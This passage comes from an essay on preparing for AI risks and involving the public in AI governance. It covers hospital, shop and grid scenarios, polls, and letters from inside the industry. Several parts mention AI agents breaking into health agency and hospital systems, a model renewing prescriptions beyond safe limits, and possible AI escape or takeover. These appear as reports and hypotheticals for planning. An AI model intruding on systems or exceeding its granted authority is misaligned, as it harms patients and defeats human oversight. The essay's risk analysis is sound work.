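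Rohrbeck and Kum call this strong evidence, which seems too generous. They could find profit figures for only 70 of the firms and market values for only 42. A fifth of 70 firms is 14, so the gap between 63 and 24 percent may reflect a difference of only five or six companies. If the listed firms resembled the full sample, only about seven of them were neurotic. The researchers treated any difference above 15 percent as significant instead of calculating how often chance would produce it. They also say that future studies should account for research spending, past performance and ownership, which theirs did not.

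The starting date is another problem. In 2008 the best performers were on average less prepared than the worst. Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that successful firms see less need to prepare, and take the result as a sign that foresight needs time to improve performance. But firms that start near the bottom have more room to rise, and a firm whose shares had collapsed in the 2008 crisis could show rapid growth by 2015 just by recovering. This might explain part of the gain, especially in market value. It doesn't easily explain why vigilant firms ended up ahead, because recovery alone should have brought them back only to the average.

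Even if the study were flawless, its findings might not apply to a hospital. All the firms were multinationals with revenues above €100 million, and the study measured profit, whereas a hospital needs to keep its wards running. The study does give some support to matching the effort to the need. The poor results of the neurotic firms also support the concern that a board can become so absorbed in distant futures that it neglects the present, though about seven listed companies are too few to establish this.

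### A hospital with one AI supplier

Suppose a general hospital buys all its AI from one supplier, under a contract with three years left. The three products draft discharge letters, transcribe clinic notes and suggest the order in which radiologists should read scans, and all run on the same developer's model. The board chooses three scenarios.

In the first, a government order takes the model out of use on a Friday afternoon, and the supplier needs six weeks to move its products to another model.

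In the second, an AI agent gets into the hospital's network. It may belong to criminals, or to a developer that has lost track of a test. The wards have no computers for three days.

In the third scenario, nothing goes wrong for a long time. The model keeps improving, doctors stop reading its letters closely, and the supplier offers an update that lets the model renew prescriptions. Some months later, a pharmacist notices that the model has been renewing a drug that several patients should have stopped taking.

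Following BCG's reasoning, the board leaves out superintelligence because it can't think of anything it would do differently. It includes the third scenario because the other two assume a sudden shock, and because ITWeb's questions about approval and checking apply to it.

| Measure | Model disappears | Agent gets in | Software gets more authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of AI products, the model behind each and the systems it can reach | Shows what will stop | Shows what an intruder could reach | Shows what the update would change |
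| Someone on every shift who may switch AI products off | Starts the manual procedure | Cuts the connections | Stops the renewals |
| Practised manual procedures | Needed for six weeks | Needed for three days | Needed during the investigation |
| Contact address that someone reads every day | Receives notice of the suspension | Receives a developer's warning | Receives notice of a changed model |
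| Second supplier using a different model | Replaces the lost products | Little help | Little help |
| Backups on a separate network | No help | Restores the records | No help |

The first four measures help in all three scenarios, so the hospital is much more likely to use them. Suppose the scenarios have chances of 10, 5 and 20 percent over the three years and don't affect one another. The chance that at least one happens is

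1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.316,

or about 32 percent. The backups are useful only in the second scenario, which has a 5 percent chance. If the board has overestimated every chance by a factor of two, the hospital still has a 17 percent chance of needing the first four. It can therefore adopt them without settling whose forecast to believe. They are also cheap, since they mostly take staff time.

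Working through the details shows where a manual procedure would fail. Suppose the hospital discharges 60 patients a day. With the software, a doctor spends five minutes checking each letter, or five hours a day. Without it, each letter takes 15 minutes, or 15 hours a day, so the hospital needs ten more hours of doctors' time every day for six weeks. If it has agreed beforehand on a short form that takes seven minutes and suits 40 of the 60 patients, the total falls to nine hours and 40 minutes, and the extra work to less than five hours. Somebody could design the form in a morning, but nobody would have that time to spare on the Monday after the model disappeared.

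The hospital needs to check which developer's model the second supplier's product runs on. If both products use the same one, the hospital would pay twice and lose both on the same day. A hospital outside the United States might also want a model that an American order can't cut off, perhaps an open-weight one running on a local server. Even if that model is weaker, it may be good enough for discharge letters.

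Separating the backups helps in only one scenario, but in that scenario the hospital could lose its patients' records. It would also help against ordinary criminals, who attacked hospitals long before AI agents existed. The work takes 12 months, so the board should probably start now. Looking for measures that help in every scenario is a good way to find cheap ones, but it would be a mistake to reject an expensive measure because it helps in only one.

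The board had planned to keep the two pages of *AI 2027* off its agenda until a developer or a security agency reported that an AI agent had disrupted a service like the hospital's. The Medicare case shows that this trigger was loosely worded. The agent entered a health agency's portal and took data, but it apparently disrupted nothing, and trustees could disagree about whether a statistics portal is like a hospital. Following Dardaman and Gupta's insistence on clear questions, the board could change the trigger to "an AI agent has entered the systems of any hospital or public health agency without permission" and make the IT manager responsible for watching for it. The Australian disclosures already meet that condition, so the two pages belong on the next agenda.

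The contracts manager watches for the first scenario. If any government or developer cuts off existing customers' access to a model for more than a day, she asks the supplier how long it would need to switch to another model, and the hospital tests the second supplier within a month.

For the third scenario, a doctor reads 50 of the month's letters closely, and three or more serious errors trigger an alarm. If the true error rate is 2 percent, chance alone will produce three or more in about 8 percent of months, so the hospital should expect roughly one false alarm a year. If the rate rises to 10 percent, the check has an 89 percent chance of catching it in the first month. While an alarm is open, the hospital gives the software no new permissions. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms, and after several of them staff would probably start to ignore the alarm.

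The board also schedules a full review every six months, in case something happens that none of the triggers covers. It drops a scenario after two years if the IT manager can show that the danger has receded.

### A small shop and a grid operator

A bookshop with three staff uses a chatbot to write descriptions of second-hand books and takes most of its payments by card. If its computers failed for three days, it might lose $5,000. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of this, and preparing would prevent the whole loss half the time. By the break-even calculation, preparation is worth about $125, or a few hours of the owner's time. She can use that time to turn on automatic updates, copy the customer list to a drive she keeps unplugged, and find out how to take payments if the card reader stops working. If the chatbot becomes unavailable, she can write the descriptions herself.

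The owner doesn't need scenarios, a trigger or a committee. If she wrote a quarterly report on AI, she would be doing more than her business needs, which Rohrbeck and Kum call neurotic. They also note that small and medium-sized firms usually think about the future informally. But Kapoor and Narayanan include small businesses among those that need AI-assisted testing, and she can't arrange that for $125. The company that hosts her website can test the software behind thousands of shops at once, so it makes more sense for the host, the bank and the card company to do this work. The teacher with the chemistry wiki is in much the same position.

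A grid operator has to do far more than the hospital, because the hospital can send ambulances elsewhere but a region has no spare grid. Most of the loss from a blackout falls on other people, so an operator that counted only its own revenue would prepare too little. It has reason to employ people who assess AI forecasts for themselves, and to consider scenarios that the hospital can skip, such as AI agents getting into several operators' control systems on the same night. Its engineers also need to practise restarting the network manually, without the usual software, and a half-day exercise once a year isn't enough.

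The operator's scenarios would also help the hospital correct its own. The hospital board assumed three days without computers but didn't consider a power cut. The hospital's generators might have fuel for two days, and its fuel supplier may depend on the same grid to run its pumps. Neither the hospital nor the supplier would be likely to notice this alone, so the operator has good reason to invite both to its next exercise.

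## Why the public might need to be involved

The grid operator can invite the hospital and its fuel supplier to an exercise, but it can't invite everyone who would lose power in a blackout. Most of them don't own a generator or have a contract with an AI company, but they have a stake in the outcome and, in a democracy, a vote.

People who want to involve the public give three reasons, each of which needs different evidence. The first is the moral claim that nobody should impose a serious risk on others without their consent. The second is a prediction that governments will neglect distant risks until voters ask them to act. The third is that citizens know things about their own values and daily lives that experts don't. If a government already took AI risks seriously, the second reason would be weaker, but the first would still apply.

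### Consent

A patient doesn't check her surgeon's estimate that an operation carries a 3 percent risk of stroke, but she decides whether to accept that risk. Nobody has that choice about living in a world with superintelligence. In 2023, Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* objected that a handful of chief executives had decided for everyone that AGI should exist, leaving the public to discuss only how to control it.

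Some of the companies' researchers now say similar things. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10 percent. A patient's consent would not be enough to justify an operation that had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone in the building.

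But the individual consent that hospitals require can't work for a whole population. If every person had a veto, one refusal would stop any new technology. It would also stop any pause, because some people could die waiting for cures that AI would have found. Suppose, with invented figures, that racing ahead brings a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. If humanity survives, there is a 40 percent chance that AI cures a cancer that would otherwise kill a particular patient in that time. Racing ahead would raise her chance of surviving the decade from zero to 36 percent, but lower a healthy 20-year-old's from about 99 to 89 percent. Even if they agreed on every figure, they could want opposite policies if they thought only of themselves.

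Consent to such risks therefore has to be collective. Pedestrians don't each agree to road traffic, but legislators set the speed limits and voters can replace the legislators. The argument shows that someone accountable should decide how much risk AI companies may impose, but not that every citizen has to study AI.

### Facts and acceptable risks

In the 1920s the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey disagreed about how much the public could contribute to technical decisions. In *Public Opinion* (1922), Lippmann argued that people respond to simplified pictures of a world too large for them to observe, and he wanted independent experts to supply officials with reliable information. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he rejected the ideal of a citizen competent to judge every public question. He thought the public could do little more than step in during a crisis and back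 one group of insiders against another, judging them by outward signs such as their willingness to follow settled rules.

Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis, but he replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that experts who lose touch with other people's needs become a class with interests of their own. The person wearing a shoe knows where it pinches, he argued, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He defined a public as the people who are affected indirectly by others' dealings, and seriously enough that somebody has to look after the consequences. The teacher whose chemistry wiki OpenAI's agents edited would belong to such a public, despite having no dealings with OpenAI.

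For AI, Lippmann is more convincing about facts and Dewey about acceptable risk. To find out how often the hospital's discharge software leaves out a medicine, someone has to read the letters and count. But counting can't settle whether one faulty letter in 50 is acceptable in exchange for letters that arrive the same day. The patients who would take the wrong tablets have at least as good a claim to decide that as the supplier. Similarly, people who test models are best placed to say whether one can escape, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how much risk of escape is worth taking for faster cures. Members of the public did far worse than experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, so there is little reason to ask them for the probabilities.

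The two kinds of decision aren't always easy to separate. When forecasters disagree as widely as they do about catastrophe, an official has to choose how much evidence to require before acting. Although this choice looks technical, it determines who bears the risk of a mistake. The risk falls on the public if the official requires proof that a model is dangerous, and on the developer if the official requires proof that it is safe.

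### Grounds that reasonable people can reject

Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that the state should not restrict people on grounds they can reasonably reject usually favours restraint. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that, in their experience, many scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill did so mainly because they thought the government was overstepping its authority by acting on premises the scholars didn't share.

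The principle can also work against the developers. A reasonable person can reject the belief that a company will keep control of a superintelligence, yet she will suffer the consequences if the state lets the company proceed and the belief is false. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the principle covers what a state does to people, not what it allows companies to do. This is a real difference, but states do restrict people who endanger others, such as someone who stores explosives beside a school. Everyone accepts that explosives are dangerous, whereas the danger of superintelligence is disputed. The principle alone can't settle which side has to convince the other.

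Policymakers have a reason to consult widely. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to prefer policies that people with very different values can accept, and officials can't identify those policies by asking AI researchers alone. Majority support isn't enough, however. If 68 percent of voters want to ban superintelligence and 25 percent don't, the principle protects the 25 percent if their reasons are good. Officials might learn those reasons from a meeting where supporters and opponents have to answer each other, since a poll doesn't collect them.

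### Whether governments wait for voters

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments need pressure from voters because lobbyists and institutions decide the outcome when the public ranks an issue low, and in 2025 the technology lobby and the Trump administration both favoured rapid development. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, produced the paper with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), so its authors had an interest in finding that campaigns matter.

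Legislators have sometimes taken an interest in AI before voters did. In June 2025, a Seismic survey in five countries found that people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Members of a House committee were already asking witnesses about superintelligence that month. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that one member, Raja Krishnamoorthi, was working on an "AGI Safety Act".

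Coxon's resignation in September 2026 had a larger effect. According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, his warning spread online and dozens of legislators from both parties were soon promoting proposals. One policy adviser said that most politicians had never heard from a researcher. Coxon was a single insider, and Trippenbach and colleagues' account suggests that it would normally take a campaign to get this much attention.

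A call for AI legislation in the US did not produce a law. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that the House had four working days left before members left to campaign, that both parties were split, and that nobody had published the text of a planned Senate bill. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, warned that emergency legislation would make the US lose the race with China. President Trump said that "we'll always have something to stop them", according to Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026).

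Most Americans disagreed with him. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* report three national polls from that autumn. The table also includes the poll on Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill and the older poll that Vox reported.

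| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% yes |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause in advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 adults | The pace of AI development | Very few would stop it completely; the general preference is to slow it |
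| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | The speed of AI's development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | How important it is that the government keeps AI under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | US adults | Whether AI's growth brings a "high risk" of each outcome | Hacking 73%, job losses 65%, human extinction 33% |

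A respondent could support a temporary pause in "advanced" AI while wanting to keep the chatbots she already uses, so support for a pause is compatible with reluctance to stop AI. CBS News found that most people want the United States to develop AI faster than China and expect it to bring medical breakthroughs. None of these results shows what respondents would give up. In the AP-NORC poll, a person could call human control, economic growth and protection for workers all very important without saying which should come first when they conflict.

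About four in ten respondents to that poll trusted neither party on AI. People who want stricter rules but trust neither party have no obvious way to vote for those rules, which may partly explain why such large majorities had so little effect. The events of 2026 count against the idea that only voters can get legislators' attention. They are compatible with the idea that passing laws takes more pressure than getting attention does, but they don't prove it, because nobody has yet seen what Congress would do if voters made AI their first concern.

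### Why warnings of extinction haven't built a movement

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public has responded weakly to extinction warnings because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

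In October 2025 the team tested 18 short messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst overall. But people aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction fourth of the six themes.

With only three messages per theme, one bad message can distort a theme's score. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of a message about an AI therapist. Without it, the other two were chosen as best about as often as worst. The method also forces people to choose, like the surveys that had them weigh climate change against unemployment, so the lowest-ranked theme may still worry people a good deal. In the ABC poll a year later, extinction again ranked below hacking and job losses, yet a third of respondents called the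 risk of extinction high.

The test doesn't show that the winning messages lead to action. In the team's focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. A warning about mass death has also succeeded at least once, when the 1983 television film *The Day After* showed a nuclear war and raised public concern. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to many viewers' memories of the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is plausible, but it means that extinction as such doesn't always put people off. Since July 2026, people have also had real AI break-ins to think about.

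The trend in public concern is unclear. The forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Seismic found concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, also citing Seismic, describe it as steady at around 60 percent. The figures probably come from different questions, so neither is a good basis for a campaign.

Their strategy is to mobilise people over jobs and children, and to use that pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. That might work politically, but it fits badly with the argument from consent. A parent who signs a petition to protect children from chatbots hasn't agreed to licences for frontier models. Congress could also satisfy her with an age limit, which would do nothing about AI agents that break into servers. Campaigners can avoid the consent problem by telling her what else the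 bill contains.

### What citizens know

The Los Angeles Times quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, who imagines self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. An economist could estimate how many drivers would lose their jobs, but Theusch knows what the job means to the people who do it and what else there is to do in his town. In Seismic's focus groups, people talked about respect and about feeling replaceable, concerns that were not visible in the American unemployment rate, which was then only 4.2 percent.

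Such knowledge is mostly about AI that people have already encountered. Nobody has daily experience of superintelligence, so by this argument citizens have less authority on distant scenarios than on discharge letters. They can still say what they would not want to hand over to a machine even if it did the job better. In the ABC poll, 62 percent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, a concern that doesn't depend on any forecast of when AGI will arrive.

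Experts tend to agree that citizens should have a say in AI governance but doubt that they will. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 European policymakers, academics and others in two rounds between April and June 2024. In the first round, about 22 of them rated the statement that the EU would establish "new participatory mechanisms for AI governance, such as citizen panels". It averaged 4.14 out of 5 for desirability and 2.82 for probability.

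Ojanen and colleagues emphasise this gap, but 2.82 is only just below the neutral score of 3, and with so few answers a difference of that size could easily come from chance. The experts were closer to undecided than to pessimistic. When they ranked five priorities for AI governance, citizen participation came last, though the average ranks ranged only from 2.81 to 3.14. That round included only two people from industry and no ordinary citizens.

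Several of the experts suggested citizens' assemblies on how a country should use AI. An assembly brings together randomly chosen people, who hear from experts on different sides, discuss the issue over several weekends and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered abortion before the country voted in 2018 to remove its constitutional ban. One expert thought it more important to decide first what citizens' views would feed into. That seems right, because an assembly whose report nobody has to answer would give only the appearance of public consent.

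An assembly on advanced AI would do better to consider what a company should have to prove before automating most of its research than to guess when superintelligence will arrive. Members could hear from both Kokotajlo and Narayanan without deciding which of them is right. But if Paul Christiano is right that a takeover could come within six to twelve months, an assembly that took a year to organise would report too late. The assembly would therefore have to set rules in advance for officials to apply in an emergency.

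### Fear, ignorance and manipulation

Telling people about distant dangers might only frighten them. Theusch mentioned the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". *Sustainable Care* (Kim, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) argues that young people become distressed and withdraw when they encounter social problems through fear and urgency and have few ways to act. The paper proposes a workshop but doesn't test this claim.

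The closest experiments don't settle the question. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which American parents read letters about climate change from imaginary people living in 2050. The letters increased the parents' empathy with those people but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations. In a pilot by Wilson, who advocates public education about AI, 100 people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent more supportive of federal regulation. Those answers don't look like fatalism, but participants could say they supported regulation without making any effort.

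People are more likely to feel powerless if a warning gives them nothing to do. The post on first sentences makes this point about extinction, which leaves nobody to rescue, and notes that meetings about new data centres have had to move outdoors to fit everyone. Residents at such a meeting know which council will vote and when. A warning about superintelligence could at least include the relevant bill, the committee responsible and the date.

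The public understands AI poorly, but that is mainly a reason not to ask it for forecasts. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, looked at four frameworks for teaching people about AI, including one from UNESCO and one from the American labour department. They conclude that all four teach people to use AI carefully but neglect how people might take part in governing it. The kind of course they want would cover who makes the rules as well as how to spot a false answer. People can also learn a subject when they have a reason to, as jurors do.

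However, apparent learning can be persuasion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that, at the Harvard event described earlier, the people who knew least beforehand changed their estimates most. This may be because they had the most to learn or because they were the easiest to sway, and the survey results don't show which.

Campaigners know that people are easy to sway. *if trying to communicate about ai risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends stories about individual people because they raise concern, but admits that the television series *Chernobyl* may have raised too much concern about nuclear power. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety groups were turning to social media creators, after their donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions. An article in the online magazine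 Persuasion complains that "terrifying fantasy" about superintelligence could drown out the sober discussion AI deserves.

Avoiding public discussion also carries risks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists as a separate risk that people might fail to deal with a danger because they find it hard to talk about. It cites an argument that climate scientists understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. Coxon's claim that many colleagues privately fear for everyone's lives suggests something similar in AI. And if safety campaigners stopped trying to persuade the public, the companies' lobbyists would carry on. *Big bang, low bar* suggests that national academies and scientific journals, which can keep some distance from the public argument, should try to improve the debate. They could start by publishing the range of expert estimates and the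 reasons for it, so that people have something to weigh against a vivid story.

### Two appeals from inside the industry

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that more than a thousand AI company employees signed in July, warns that AI could soon advance faster than people can understand or control it. It says that "society at large" may need the option to buy time, but it asks only the American government for the tools to do so. This is close to Lippmann's picture, in which informed insiders advise officials.

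The signatories agreed on less than their number suggests. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admires the drafting. The letter speaks of "pacing" instead of a pause, asks only for the means to slow down later, and doesn't spell out the threat to human existence, so people with different views could sign it.

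That helped to build a coalition, but it makes the letter less useful as a basis for public consent. A reader learns that control might fail, but not what would happen then or how likely the signatories think failure is. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quotes Anthropic's response that slowing down would let society "prepare", but a hospital board would want to know what to prepare for.

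On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, addressed a much wider audience. Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports that he said superintelligence is arriving and that what humanity does over the next year will have great consequences. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* adds that he called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and wanted the industry to leave its default path. In a separate post he defended Meta's record, including its decision to delay its Muse model for months.

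Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, objecting that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian would stop training new frontier models, negotiate with China, and let society "deliberate broadly about how to proceed". The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and thought the danger lay in the people who control the technology.

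Representative Yassamin Ansari responded the same day by calling for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and said it couldn't wait until 2027. Sanders urged the new Democratic majority to do much the same. He and Casar had introduced their bill in September, so Wang's post gave him another argument for a position he already held.

Wang's evidence included the still unverified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which few voters could judge. They can still ask what test result would make Meta stop, and who besides Meta would see that result. Wang answers neither question in his post, and a legislator could put both to him at a hearing.
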